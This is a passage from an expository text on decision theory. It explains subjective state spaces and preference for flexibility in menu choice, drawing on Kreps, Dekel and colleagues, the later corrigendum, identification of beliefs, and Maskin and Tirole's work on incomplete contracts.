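The proof of uniqueness is easiest to picture with three prizes, where each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three sure prizes. In each state, the agent's indifference curves are parallel straight lines, because expected utility is a weighted average of the prizes' utilities. A lower contour set consists of the lotteries on one of these lines and all the lotteries the agent ranks below them in that state.

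Suppose two finite sets of states fit the same ranking, and one set includes a state s₀ that the other lacks. The argument by Dekel and colleagues runs as follows:

1. For every state in either set, pick an indifference line and keep only the lotteries on or below it. Let x be the menu of lotteries that remain. Since the lines are straight and no two states have the same lower contour sets, one can place them so that each forms part of the boundary of x.
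2. Remove the line for s₀. The lotteries it excluded come back, giving a larger menu x′.
3. In every state other than s₀, the best utility is the same in x and x′, because both menus reach that state's line and neither crosses it. In s₀, x′ offers something better.
4. The set without s₀ therefore implies that the agent is indifferent between x and x′. Both sets describe the same ranking, so the aggregator for the set with s₀ must ignore this gain.
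5. Essentially any comparison in which only s₀ matters can take this form. The aggregator therefore always ignores s₀, which contradicts the requirement that every state be relevant.

For the agent who likes longer menus, let x′ be the menu of all lotteries that give no item a probability above one half. This menu is a smaller triangle whose corners are the three coin flips between two items. The best utility in x′ is 1.5 in all six states, whether or not the state has ties, so the menu's value is 4.5 with either set of states.

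Cutting off the corner near the flip between items 1 and 2 gives a smaller menu, with no lottery worth more than 1.4 in strict state B. The other two coin flips remain, and at least one of them is worth 1.5 in each of the other states. The smaller menu is therefore still worth 4.5 with tied states, but only 4.4 with strict states. No ranking of menus can fit both, because the agent either prefers to keep the corner or is indifferent to losing it.

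The argument requires indifference curves to be straight lines. If they could bend, a combination of other states might reproduce the boundary that s₀ contributes, and the observer could no longer isolate s₀.

### From the ranking to the states

To find the unique set of states, Dekel and colleagues start with every possible taste and discard those that aren't needed to represent the ranking of menus.

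It is enough to study closed, convex menus, which contain their boundaries and have no holes or dents. By continuity, adding lotteries that a menu's options already approximate arbitrarily closely makes no difference, because the distance between the original and enlarged menus is zero. By indifference to randomization, adding every mixture of a menu's options makes no difference either.

With K prizes, a taste can be described by a list of K utilities. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries. Requiring the utilities to sum to 0 and their squares to sum to 1 therefore leaves exactly one list for each possible taste except complete indifference. With three prizes, these lists form a circle, and each point on it is a direction in which the agent might want to move within the triangle of lotteries.

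A menu's support function σ_x gives the best expected utility that the menu offers for each taste s:

σ_x(s) = max Σ β(bᵢ) sᵢ, where the maximum is over lotteries β in x and the sum is over prizes bᵢ.

On the circle, σ_x(s) measures how far the menu x extends in direction s. These distances determine the menu, because a lottery belongs to it exactly when the lottery's utility is at most σ_x(s) for every taste s. A larger menu has a larger support function, and the support function of a mixture of two menus is the average of their support functions with the same weights.

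A theorem by Gérard Debreu guarantees that some continuous function V gives preferred menus higher values. Since each closed, convex menu x has its own support function σ_x, one can write V(x) as W(σ_x). This already has the required form, with every taste as a state and W as the aggregator, but most tastes may be irrelevant.

To remove those, Dekel and colleagues keep a taste only if, for every neighborhood around it, the agent is not indifferent between some pair of menus whose support functions differ only within that neighborhood. They then have to show that discarding all the other tastes at once loses nothing.

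Suppose it did. Then there would be two menus, x and a larger menu x′ containing it, that differ only in discarded tastes but that the agent does not consider equally good. Suppose x′ is better. Consider the menus between x and x′ that are no better than x and differ from x′ only in discarded tastes. Take one, y, that cannot be enlarged without leaving this set. Pick a smooth point on the boundary of y that lies inside x′, and add a lottery to y just beyond that point. If the lottery is close enough, adding it changes the support function only for tastes very near a single discarded taste, so it cannot improve the menu. The enlarged menu is therefore still no better than x, which contradicts the choice of y. The same argument works if x is better.

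Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) give a complete proof for the additive formula in *Supplement to “Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space”*. Independence lets them choose V so that the value of a mixture of two menus is the same mixture of their values. They assign a value of 0 to the lottery that makes all prizes equally likely. Its support function is also 0 everywhere, since the utilities in each taste sum to 0. This makes W linear, meaning that it preserves addition and scaling whenever the result is also a support function.

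Most continuous functions on the set of tastes are not support functions of any menu, but rescaled differences of two support functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Therefore, as long as small changes in a support function have proportionately small effects on W, W has a unique continuous linear extension to all continuous functions.

The weights come from the Riesz representation theorem, which shows that any continuous, linear rule for turning such functions into numbers is an integral of the function's values against some measure. Applied to σ_x, this integral is the additive formula. The tastes that carry weight are the agent's subjective states, and if adding options never makes a menu worse, the measure is never negative.

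### Two axioms that were too weak

In 2007, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini published a corrigendum with Todd Sarver because two of their existence theorems needed stronger axioms. The uniqueness result still held, and they used it to explain one of the errors.

That error concerned rankings with a strictly increasing aggregator, under which a menu improves whenever its best option in any one state improves. The 2001 paper had characterized these rankings by monotonicity and a weak form of independence, which required only that mixing preserve a strict improvement from adding options. The paper claimed in a footnote that mixing would then preserve indifference as well.

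Jacob Sagi found a counterexample with three prizes, a, b and c, whose utilities are 0, 0 and 2 in one state and 0, 1 and 2 in another. The agent values a menu by multiplying its best utilities in the two states. Adding b to {a} leaves the product at 0, even though b is better than a in the second state. But if the agent mixes each menu equally with {c}, adding b raises the value from 1 to 1.5. The agent satisfies the original axioms, yet no strictly increasing aggregator fits its ranking. Since the states are unique, choosing different ones doesn't solve this. The corrected axiom requires mixing to preserve indifference as well as strict preference when one menu contains the other.

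Christopher Chambers first pointed out the error in the additive theorem. Its proof relied on W remaining continuous when extended from support functions to their differences, which does not follow from the continuity axiom. The proof requires Lipschitz continuity, a fixed limit on how much value can differ between two menus relative to the distance between them.

The counterexample uses a taste s* and a sequence of tastes s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on that approach it, with sₙ at distance 1/n². The agent values a menu by

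W(σ) = Σ [σ(sₙ) − σ(s*)], taken over all n.

Each term is at most 1/n² in size, so the sum is finite. The agent satisfies continuity and independence. But writing its ranking in the additive form would require a weight of 1 on each of infinitely many tastes and an infinite negative weight on s*, and no finite measure has such weights. Extending a suitable menu by a small distance ε in the direction of s* lowers its value, and the ratio of this loss to ε grows without limit as ε shrinks.

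The corrigendum therefore added an axiom called L continuity. It requires that there be a good menu x*, a bad menu x⁎ and a number N that satisfy a condition on nearby menus. If two menus x and y are within a small distance ε of each other, replacing a share Nε of x with x* and the same share of y with x⁎ must make the altered x at least as good as the altered y. A small difference between menus can thus always be offset by a proportionately small compensation.

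This correction makes no difference for agents who value flexibility, because monotonicity implies L continuity, as Dekel and colleagues show in the supplement. If x* is the menu of all lotteries, x⁎ is the equal-chance lottery, and N is the number of prizes, then the adjusted version of x contains the adjusted version of y, so an agent who never minds extra options likes it at least as much. The counterexample works only because its agent puts a negative weight on s*. Dekel and colleagues note that L continuity is also unnecessary when the agent has finitely many subjective states.

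### The price of uniqueness

The states are unique only among those that obey expected utility theory. Nehring instead obtained uniqueness by allowing each state's utility to take only two values. Dekel and colleagues observe that his approach typically uses more states than necessary.

For example, the two moods of the diner choosing among hot, medium and mild curry gave menus values of 2, 3 or 4. If each state may only divide curries into good and worthless, reproducing those values takes four states of equal weight. Only hot is good in the first state, hot and medium in the second, medium and mild in the third, and only mild in the fourth. Each restriction singles out one set of states, but the sets differ, so a set's uniqueness cannot show that the diner has those states in mind.

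Without any restriction, menus of lotteries don't settle the matter either. Suppose an agent has two moods, one in which it wants only steak and one in which it wants only fish, and adds the best utilities in them, a₁ and a₂. One can add a third mood in which the agent values a lottery by the probability of steak or the probability of fish, whichever is higher. The best utility in this mood, a₃, is always the larger of a₁ and a₂. The aggregator

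½(a₁ + a₂) + ½ min(a₁, a₂) + ½a₃

increases strictly with all three utilities but always equals a₁ + a₂. The agent's ranking of menus is unchanged, and no choice among them could show whether the third mood exists.

Dekel and colleagues' second argument for the restriction is that it yields the simplest explanation. Suppose a ranking has a representation with a strictly increasing aggregator and finitely many states that obey expected utility theory. Any other representation with a strictly increasing aggregator then has either the same states or a larger number of them.

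For each expected utility state, take the lower contour set bounded by the state's indifference line through a lottery β inside the triangle. Adding any lottery from beyond that line makes this menu strictly better. In any rival representation, the menu must therefore be an intersection of lower contour sets, which have to be convex. A finite intersection of convex sets can have one straight edge across the whole triangle only if one of the sets already has that edge, so the rival needs a state with the same lower contour set. No single rival state can replace two of the original ones, because a state's lower contour sets are nested and the original states' sets through β are not. The rival must therefore have at least as many states as the original. It can have exactly as many only if its states are the same, which takes a further argument to prove.

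The simplest explanation can still be wrong about the agent. Suppose a diner must open red or white wine before learning whether the kitchen will serve steak or fish, and enjoys the meal only if the wine matches. The diner values a lottery over steak and fish by the higher of its two probabilities, as in the third mood above, and knows this in advance. A menu is worth as much as its best lottery, so the diner never values flexibility. Yet the general formula describes the diner with two states, one for steak and one for fish, and an aggregator that takes the larger of the two best utilities.

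Dekel and colleagues acknowledge such cases, in which the true set of states has one member but the derived set has several. The diner's preferences would violate independence, because the diner is indifferent between committing to steak and committing to fish but likes a coin flip between them less. Even the mildest axiom excludes some reasonable agents. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to choosing which child gets it, and would then value the chance to randomize even though nothing about the future is unclear.

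Sagi (2006), in *What is an ‘endogenous state space’?*, points out that an agent's later rankings need not match any of the utilities in the formula. He defines the state space from the ranking of menus, without treating each state as a ranking that the agent will later have. His definition agrees with the unique set that Dekel and colleagues derived, and extends it. An observer can therefore accept that the derived states describe how the agent chooses among menus, but doubt that they predict what the agent will pick from a menu.

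## What do the derived states measure, and what do they leave unknown?

Only one set of expected utility states fits an agent's ranking of menus of lotteries, so an observer can compare two agents by comparing their states. Dekel and colleagues define three comparisons by how agents respond when a menu gets longer, and show what each implies about the states.

### Comparing two agents

The definitions apply to every pair of menus x and x′:

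- Agent 2 desires more flexibility than agent 1 if, whenever agent 1 strictly prefers x ∪ x′ to x, agent 2 does too.
- Agent 2 desires more restrictions than agent 1 if, whenever agent 1 strictly prefers x to x ∪ x′, agent 2 does too.
- Agent 2 is more uncertain than agent 1 if, whenever agent 1 is not indifferent between x and x ∪ x′, agent 2 is not indifferent either.

The last definition lets the agents disagree about whether an addition is good. If agent 1 wants cake on the menu and agent 2 wants it kept off, both can imagine a circumstance in which cake matters.

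A subjective state is positive if improving the best option in that state, without changing how good the best option is in any other state, sometimes makes a menu better, and negative if it sometimes makes a menu worse. If agent 2 desires more flexibility than agent 1, agent 2's positive states include all of agent 1's. If agent 2 desires more restrictions, its negative states include all of agent 1's. If agent 2 is more uncertain, its full set of states includes all of agent 1's. With infinitely many states, the same holds for the closures of these sets.

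The reason is similar to the one behind uniqueness. Suppose agent 1 has a positive state and prefers the larger of two menus that differ only in what they offer in that state. Agent 2 must also prefer the larger menu. The extra lotteries are useful only in that state, so agent 2 must have it too.

For agents whose aggregator is strictly increasing, the converse also holds. If agent 2 has all of agent 1's states, then any addition that agent 1 values improves the best available option in at least one of those states, so agent 2 values it too. The comparison therefore depends only on which tastes an agent allows for, not on their weights. Suppose one diner gives the steak mood a weight of 0.9 and the chicken mood 0.1, while another gives each 0.5. Adding chicken to {steak} is worth 0.1 to the first diner and 0.5 to the second, yet by this definition each desires at least as much flexibility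 as the other. Many pairs of agents can't be compared, such as a diner who might want steak or fish and one who might want steak or soup.

### States that count against a menu

Negative states describe agents who would rather not have some options later. Suppose an agent can commit today to a menu of snacks. One menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another replaces the sweet snack with a salty one. The agent expects that it might crave something sweet or something salty, and would prefer not to give in to either craving. Dekel and colleagues point out that such an agent may like a menu of all three snacks less than either shorter menu.

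Suppose the healthy snack is worth 10 in a positive state, the sweet snack is worth 3 in one negative state, and the salty snack is worth 3 in another. Each snack is worth 0 in the other two states. The agent values a menu by adding its best utility in the positive state and subtracting its best utility in each negative state.

| Menu | Positive state | Sweet craving | Salty craving | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
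| Healthy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Healthy, sweet | 10 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| Healthy, salty | 10 | 0 | −3 | 7 |
| All three | 10 | −3 | −3 | 4 |

In the state with the sweet craving, the agent likes the sweet snack best, so a high utility there means that the craving is satisfied. The minus sign means that the agent disapproves of this today. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model of temptation excludes this agent because it requires the union of two menus to rank between them, and this requirement allows only one negative state.

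A state can be both positive and negative if the agent doesn't add up utilities across states. For example, if the agent multiplies the best utilities in two states, a gain in one helps when the utility in the other is above zero and hurts when it is below zero. The independence axiom rules this out, so under the additive formula each state always counts in the same direction.

An observer can interpret these signs only if the agent's ranking of menus determines them. For menus of definite options, Dekel and colleagues construct two additive formulas that represent the same ranking but give one ex post preference a weight of 2 in the first and −1 in the second, so an observer could not tell whether the agent welcomes or fears it. The ranking does determine the sign when the menus contain lotteries.

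### Why the probabilities stay hidden

Each weight combines a state's probability with the scale of its utilities, so doubling every utility in a state and halving the state's probability leaves its contribution to every menu's value unchanged.

The diner in the earlier example is equally likely to be hungry or not. If the probability of hunger falls from one half to one quarter, the probability of not being hungry rises to three quarters, so the utilities in that state must shrink by a third to compensate.

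| | Hungry | Not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Steak | 10 | 2 |
| Fish | 4 | 6 |
| New probability | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Steak | 20 | 4/3 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 |

Both versions assign 6 to {steak}, 5 to {fish} and 8 to {steak, fish}. They also assign the same value to every menu of lotteries, because each state's probability multiplied by its utilities is the same in both. One can replace the probabilities μ(s) with any other positive probabilities μ̂(s), without changing the value of any menu, by multiplying the utilities in each state s by μ(s)/μ̂(s).

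Savage could separate beliefs from tastes because he assumed that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Under that assumption, someone who would rather win $100 when it rains than when it is dry must think rain more likely. But an agent values flexibility because its tastes will vary from state to state. Dekel and colleagues observe that this variation violates the assumption needed to infer the agent's probabilities from its choices.

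This matters if the hidden states stand for things the agent suspects but cannot name. Suppose the investor in Haiti suspects a one-in-ten chance that the investment will lose 100. Its choices would be the same if it thought the bad case had a one-in-a-hundred chance and every utility in that case were ten times as large, with the utilities in the good case slightly reduced. So an observer cannot tell a fairly likely problem from an unlikely one with much higher stakes.

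### A common measure across states

To recover the probabilities, the observer needs something whose value can be compared across states. Dekel and colleagues suggest money. The agent now ranks menus whose options combine a dish with a sum of money, and values a menu by

V(x) = Σ μ(s) max [U(dish, s) + W(money)],

where the sum is over states and the maximum is over the options in x. The value of money, W, does not depend on s.

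Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to the diner in either mood. If a restaurant offers a dollar with the steak on the menu {steak, fish}, the diner will collect it only when hungry, because otherwise the fish is worth 6 and the steak plus the dollar is worth only 3. With even odds of hunger, the dollar adds half a unit to the menu's value. The diner is therefore indifferent between this offer and a 50 percent chance of a dollar with either dish. If the probability of hunger were one quarter, a 25 percent chance would make the diner indifferent.

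Dekel and colleagues only sketched the idea, and Schenone (2016) proved that it works in *Identifying subjective beliefs in subjective state space models*. If utility is a sum of separate terms, one of which is the same in every state, the agent's beliefs are uniquely determined, and the model needs no observable states of the world.

However, the test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the diner whether or not he is hungry. A diner who gives hunger a probability of one quarter, but values a dollar three times as much when hungry, would accept the same trade as the diner with even odds. This is a serious weakness for unforeseen contingencies, because revolutions and bank failures often change what money is worth.

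*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) uses public information instead. For example, a retailer signs a contract today for an order it will place tomorrow. Demand will be high or low, and only the retailer will find out which. Consumer confidence will also be high or low, and everyone will see it. The contract can therefore give the retailer one menu of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low. Kreps (1992) uses contracts of the same form but lets tastes depend directly on the observable circumstance. In Sadowski's model, consumer confidence affects only how likely each taste is.

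Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely. The supplier offers to raise the chance of a large delivery in the option that the retailer would take when demand is high. The retailer is indifferent between a one-point rise that applies only if confidence is high and a two-point rise that applies only if it is low. The retailer must then think high demand is twice as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. The value of a large delivery doesn't affect this conclusion, because it is the same in both cases.

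Suppose a similar test shows that the retailer thinks low demand is one third as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. Both answers can hold only if the retailer puts the probability of high demand at 80 percent when confidence is high and 40 percent when it is low.

If consumer confidence carried no information about demand, both tests would give equal likelihoods and any probability of high demand would fit. In general, the observer needs at least as many observable circumstances as there are relevant tastes, and the agent's beliefs in those circumstances must differ enough to be linearly independent. The observer also needs to see how the agent trades off improvements in one circumstance against improvements in another. To apply this to an agent with vague suspicions, the observer would have to find public signals that make the agent more or less wary.

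Sadowski shows that assuming tastes do not depend directly on the observable circumstances places no restriction on how the agent ranks contracts. The assumption is therefore easy to adopt but cannot be tested with those rankings. Sadowski hopes the result will support the common assumption in the theory of incomplete contracts that parties who know each other's rankings of contracts also share beliefs about each other's future tastes.

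### Acts that lead to menus

Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) also combines menus with external states. The agent ranks acts that assign a menu to each state of the world, and its ranking satisfies Savage's axioms. One further axiom requires the agent to prefer acts that offer more opportunities in expectation.

The extra choices show how much better one menu is than another, which Kreps's ranking does not show. Kreps's diner values {steak, chicken} at 1, {steak} at 0.9 and {chicken} at 0.1, and so is indifferent between {steak} and an act that gives {steak, chicken} with probability 8/9 and {chicken} otherwise. The weights constructed from closed menus gave the same ranking with values of 18, 15 and 3, but a diner with those values would be indifferent at a probability of 8/10, so the observer can now tell the two diners apart.

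The acts also reveal the probabilities of the external states, but not those of the hidden moods. Nehring's restriction to two levels of utility in each mood makes the moods' weights unique, but each weight still combines the mood's probability with the gap between its two levels. Assuming this gap is the same in every mood would turn the weights into probabilities, but the agent's choices don't justify that assumption.

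The weights may not represent beliefs. In an earlier working paper, *Preference For Flexibility And Freedom Of Choice In A Savage Framework*, Nehring applies the same kind of formula to freedom of choice, summing over attributes of an agent's freedom. A large weight could then mean that an attribute is important, regardless of how likely the agent is to need it.

### Asking about states of mind

Another approach is to ask the agent to compare its moods directly. *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2016) describes a person whose choices depend on a randomly selected "state of mind", which includes beliefs and attitudes to risk. The model uses a ranking of imaginary lotteries as well as the ranking of menus. Each prize in these lotteries is an option paired with a state of mind. The paper's example is a person who would rather hear Beethoven's Ninth Symphony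 in a good mood than Mozart's Requiem while depressed.

It would help to know whether the diner would rather eat fish while hungry or while not hungry. Under the original utilities, fish is worth 4 when the diner is hungry and 6 otherwise, so the diner would rather eat it when not hungry. Under the rescaled utilities, the values are 8 and 4, so the preference reverses. If the two rankings both obey expected utility theory and agree where they overlap, and every state of mind matters to the person's choices, then the probabilities of the states of mind are unique and predict how often the person will choose one option over another.

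People cannot choose their moods, so Karni and Safra accept that this second ranking "can only be expressed verbally". They also start from a given list of states of mind instead of deriving one from the ranking of menus. Someone who suspects that an investment might go wrong for reasons they can't describe would struggle to say how good it would be to own an umbrella if it did.

Observers can avoid these questions by collecting more data on choices. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) identify the probabilities by also using what the agent later picks from its menus. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) uses similar data for agents who sometimes prefer commitment. In *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, Krishna and Sadowski (2012) identify beliefs about changing tastes from choices in a many-period problem. They can then take the weights into account when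 comparing agents. A greater preference for flexibility corresponds to beliefs that are, roughly speaking, more spread out.

### If later tastes do not obey expected utility

The derived states also depend on the assumption that every ex post preference obeys expected utility theory. This assumption fails for a diner who must open the wine before learning which dish the kitchen will serve. In *Subjective states*, Epstein and Seo (2009) offer what they call a more robust model, with axioms for a range of other hypotheses about those preferences.

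Their agent ranks random menus, in which chance decides which menu the agent will receive. Suppose a coin toss gives the wine drinker either the menu {steak} or the menu {fish} before the wine is open. The wine drinker can then choose a wine that matches. If the menu's only option is instead a coin toss between the dishes, held after the wine is open, there is an even chance of a bad match. The standard argument for independence treats the two cases as equivalent, but an observer who sees how the wine drinker ranks random menus can tell them apart.

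Epstein and Seo show that the ranking of random menus determines the state space in a certain sense. In their model, one agent can also be more averse than another to "flexibility-risk", presumably the risk of receiving a menu with little useful choice. Two agents could want the same options but feel differently about a gamble between a long menu and a short one.

Even positive and negative states depend on the hypothesis used to derive them. *Closure operators* (2022) replaces indifference to randomization with other rules about which additions to a menu make no difference, and obtains analogous sets of positive and negative states. An observer who reports an agent's states should therefore also state which rule produced them.

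### What the number of states means

A larger state space means that the agent allows for more distinct tastes that could affect the value of the agent's menus. The number of tastes can differ from the number of events that might cause them. If a revolution, a bank failure and a new tax would all lead the investor to rank lotteries the same way, they count as one state. Doubling all the utilities makes a taste stronger but doesn't add a state either.

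The number of subjective states also depends on which prizes the observer includes. With two prizes, an agent can only prefer one or the other, so it can have at most two states however many surprises it expects. Adding a third prize allows infinitely many possible states, because the agent can value the middle prize anywhere between the best and the worst.

Some contingencies do not appear in the derived states. Dekel and colleagues note that a state in which the agent is indifferent among all lotteries can never be relevant. For example, a diner's fear that the restaurant will burn down gives no reason to prefer one menu to another, since no dish would be available. An observer would therefore derive the same states for an agent who fears many such disasters as for one who fears none.

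Conversely, an agent can have many subjective states and still foresee everything. A shopper who knows that only price and quality matter, but not how much weight to give each, can have infinitely many. Dekel and colleagues originally called their paper *A Unique Subjective State Space for Unforeseen Contingencies*, but later dropped the last three words. In the published version, they generally use the term "subjective contingencies", which leaves open whether the agent foresees them.

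## Does a preference for flexibility prove that the agent fails to foresee something?

The argument that it does starts from how little the observer has to assume. Savage's theory requires the observer to list the possible states before the agent chooses anything, whereas a ranking of menus requires only a list of options. Dekel and colleagues think this difference leaves room for unforeseen contingencies. They picture an agent who knows that one variable matters and that others matter too, but cannot say what the others are. This agent can't work out what each act would yield in every state, but it can still prefer {steak, fish} to {steak}.

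The agent has a good reason to prefer the longer menu. It expects to learn things later that it can't describe today, so it can't plan for them. Keeping its options open lets it respond to whatever it learns. That is why Kreps took a reluctance to commit as the sign that a person expects surprises.

According to this argument, people who expect surprises will want flexibility. To prove from this preference that someone has failed to foresee something, an observer would have to rule out other states of mind that might also lead to it.

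### Foreseen payoffs with unknown causes

Dekel and colleagues raise the main difficulty with their own model. Each state they derive is a possible ranking of the options, so the set of states covers every way the agent's tastes might turn out. They set out to model an agent who cannot think of all external possibilities, but their formula describes an agent who has a coherent view of all payoff possibilities. If the agent really has that view, they ask, "do we really have unforeseen contingencies?"

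The investor who suspects a loss in Haiti but can't identify the cause may already have considered what matters for their decision. They have if they have in mind a case in which the investment pays −100, whatever the cause.

Dekel and colleagues don't take a side and describe two ways to read their formula. On a literal reading, the agent lists possible payoffs in place of the events it can't list, and chooses the menu with the highest value. Arguably, nothing that matters to this agent is unforeseen. On an "as if" reading, the formula is only the observer's summary of the agent's ranking of menus, and the agent may be unable to imagine the situations that the states stand for.

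Economists usually don't need to decide between such readings. If a person's bets satisfy Savage's axioms, an economist can predict further bets by treating the person as having probabilities, whether or not the person thinks about probabilities. But someone looking for evidence of unforeseen contingencies wants to know what the agent has in mind, and can't settle that with a formula that predicts choices equally well under either reading.

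### Why the reading matters for contracts

The two readings have different consequences for people who sign contracts. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that parties who can't describe the future may still be able to write a contract as good as one that describes it fully. This result, which they call the irrelevance theorem, requires the parties to foresee their possible payoffs and the probability of each.

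Suppose a buyer and a seller know that three versions of a product will be possible, but have no idea what they will look like. They foresee that one version will be worth 10 to the buyer and cost 6 to make, one will be worth 7 and cost 2, and one will be worth 4 and cost 1. They can number the versions in that order and agree to trade number 2, which creates the largest gain. Once the versions exist, they match the numbers to the products. If they are unsure about the values and costs, they can agree in the contract on a number for each set of payoffs they consider possible.

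A court may be unable to check those values and costs, so the contract must also give the parties a reason to report them honestly. In an example from Maskin (2002), *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, a seller pays for research that makes a good more valuable to the buyer, and the buyer pays to develop an input that makes the good cheaper to produce. Before they trade, the buyer announces the good's value and the seller announces its cost. Each may challenge the other's figure.

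Suppose the good is worth 10 to the buyer, who announces 6 to lower the price. If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer must pay the seller a fine and then choose between buying the good for 8 and not trading. A buyer who valued the good at 6 would refuse to trade, but this one buys, which exposes the lie. If the announcement had been true, the challenge would have failed and the seller would have paid twice the fine. Both parties can foresee this, so both tell the truth.

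The contract sets the price at the announced value plus the announced cost plus a constant. After paying for production, the seller is left with the good's value to the buyer plus the constant, minus research spending. The seller therefore spends an extra dollar on research exactly when it raises the good's value by more than a dollar. Similar reasoning gives the buyer the right incentive to invest in the input. The parties get the best possible outcome without describing the good in advance.

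Renegotiation could undermine this arrangement. The seller must pay the doubled fine to an outsider, because a buyer who received it would want valid challenges to fail. But when the fine is due, both parties would rather split the money than give it away. Maskin therefore replaces the fine with a gamble in which the seller is equally likely to pay the buyer a large sum or receive the same sum from them. A risk-averse seller dislikes the gamble, but the buyer gains nothing from it on average.

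The irrelevance theorem also requires the contract to leave the parties equally well off in any two states that differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's payoffs from then on. A contract that pays a manager according to profit may violate this condition. The level of profit need not change what the employer or the manager wants, but pay depends on it because it is evidence of how hard the manager worked. Maskin and Tirole give examples in which their conditions fail and the inability to describe states matters.

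If the literal reading of the derived states is correct, two people who value flexibility may already have the foresight that the irrelevance theorem requires, and their inability to name events would not explain why they sign a vague contract. If only the "as if" reading is correct, the two people have no list of payoffs to number and seem unable to use the mechanism, as Dekel and colleagues note. In their survey three years earlier, Dekel and colleagues had doubted the assumption that people facing unforeseen contingencies would anticipate their payoffs correctly, but they didn't expect dropping it to have much effect.

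Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect real people to forecast their payoffs. But the vagueness of real contracts doesn't show that people fail to forecast them. Maskin notes that parties may also leave something out because a court could not verify it or because writing it down would cost too much.

### The same ranking from an agent who knows everything

Piermont proved that a ranking of menus satisfies Kreps's axioms exactly when it could belong to an agent who is aware of every option and reasons perfectly about what it knows, so the literal reading is possible for every such ranking.

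The theorem uses a different dominance relation between menus from the one in Kreps's own proof. In Piermont's sense, menu x dominates menu y if the agent knows today that, whatever happens, it will later know of an item in x that is at least as good as everything in y, even if it does not yet know which item. Suppose steak will be best and soup worst in one state, soup best and steak worst in the other, and fish in between in both. Then {steak, soup} strictly dominates {fish}, because either steak or soup will be better than fish. The theorem requires only that the agent's full ranking of menus agree with every case of dominance. Neither {steak} nor {soup} dominates the other, so the agent may rank them either way.

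To prove that every ranking of Kreps's kind has such an explanation, Piermont starts with the hidden states in Kreps's formula and builds an agent around them:

1. Each hidden state becomes a real state of the world, in which the agent's utilities are the ones Kreps's formula assigns to that state.
2. Today the agent knows all these states and considers each of them possible.
3. Before choosing from the menu, the agent learns which state holds.
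4. The agent is aware of every option throughout.

If x dominates y for this agent, the best option in x is at least as good as the best option in y in every state, so the sum of the best utilities across states is at least as high for x. If the dominance is strict, the best option in x is better in at least one state, so x has a higher total. The original ranking therefore agrees with dominance, as the theorem requires.

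Conversely, suppose a fully aware agent's ranking agrees with dominance. If two menus offer the same best utility in every state, each dominates the other, so the agent must be indifferent between them. The value of a menu therefore depends only on the best utility it offers in each state, and it rises whenever that utility rises in some state and falls in none. This is Kreps's formula with a strictly increasing aggregator, which represents exactly the rankings that satisfy his axioms.

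The construction assumes that the agent knows about states that existed only in the observer's formula, and it leaves the agent's choices unchanged. It also works for menus of lotteries when the additive formula has finitely many states and positive weights. The observer can then use uniqueness to determine which states fit the ranking, but not whether the agent has them in mind.

Any ranking of menus that satisfies Kreps's axioms could come from an agent who foresees everything, so such a ranking can't prove that an agent has missed something. But Piermont doesn't conclude that people who value flexibility foresee everything. They may well want it because they anticipate unforeseen contingencies.

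### Three diners

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each choose a menu today for a dinner next month, and soup and salad are the only dishes. Ana has considered everything that could affect her choice, and only the weather does. On a cold evening, soup is worth 8 to her and salad 2. On a warm evening, soup is worth 2 and salad 6. She thinks cold and warm evenings are equally likely, and she will know the weather when she orders.

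Ben and Cara will both be taking a medicine that might make soup taste metallic, and neither has thought of this. Ben has noticed that his plans for distant dinners often go wrong. He can't say what might put him off soup, but he ranks menus as if it were equally likely that soup will be worth 8 and salad 2, or that soup will be worth 2 and salad 6. Cara is sure that soup will be worth 8 to her and salad 2.

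| Diner | {soup} | {salad} | {soup, salad} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Cara | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Ana and Ben rank these menus the same way, and they would also agree on every menu of lotteries over soup and salad, because the formula uses the same utilities and weights for both. Yet Ana has overlooked nothing, so a preference for flexibility does not prove that someone has failed to foresee something. People can also fail to foresee something without preferring flexibility, as Cara does when she overlooks the medicine but would pay nothing to keep salad on the menu.

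Kreps asked only about people who know that they can't predict everything, so Cara doesn't contradict him. But she is a problem for anyone who wants to use a taste for flexibility as a sign that someone has failed to foresee something, because her ranking looks just like that of a diner who has correctly foreseen that she will want soup.

### Removing the flexibility that known states explain

A better test would separate Ana from Ben by letting menus depend on the weather. An observer could offer each diner a plan that fixes one dish for cold evenings and one for warm evenings, and see how much more the diner values having both dishes available. More generally, the observer would let menus depend on every state the observer can list, and treat any remaining demand for flexibility as a sign of an unforeseen contingency. This follows Kreps's suggestion that a person who expects surprises will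 resist even a plan that covers every circumstance they can foresee.

The test works for Ana and Ben. Ana is happy to commit to soup if it is cold and salad if it is warm, because that is what she would order anyway. If Ben's unknown reason has nothing to do with the weather, his best plan is soup whatever the weather, which is worth 5. Having both dishes available is worth 7, so his remaining demand is 2.

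The observer may not know in advance which listed states matter to the agent, or which ones the agent expects to learn about. Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022), in *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, show how to tell when listed states explain all of the agent's demand for flexibility. Their agent chooses both what it will be told about the state of the world and which menu it will receive in each case. The agent may also expect to learn something that the observer doesn't see it learn, which they call hidden information.

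Their central condition applies whenever the agent likes two menus combined better than either alone. Some event in the observer's list must then account for the difference. For Ana's menus {soup} and {salad}, that event is a cold evening, and it has to pass four checks:

- If Ana knows that the evening will be cold, she gains nothing from adding salad to {soup}.
- If she knows that it will be warm, she gains nothing from adding soup to {salad}.
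- She is indifferent between {soup, salad} and an arrangement that tells her the weather and gives her {soup} if it is cold and {salad} if it is warm.
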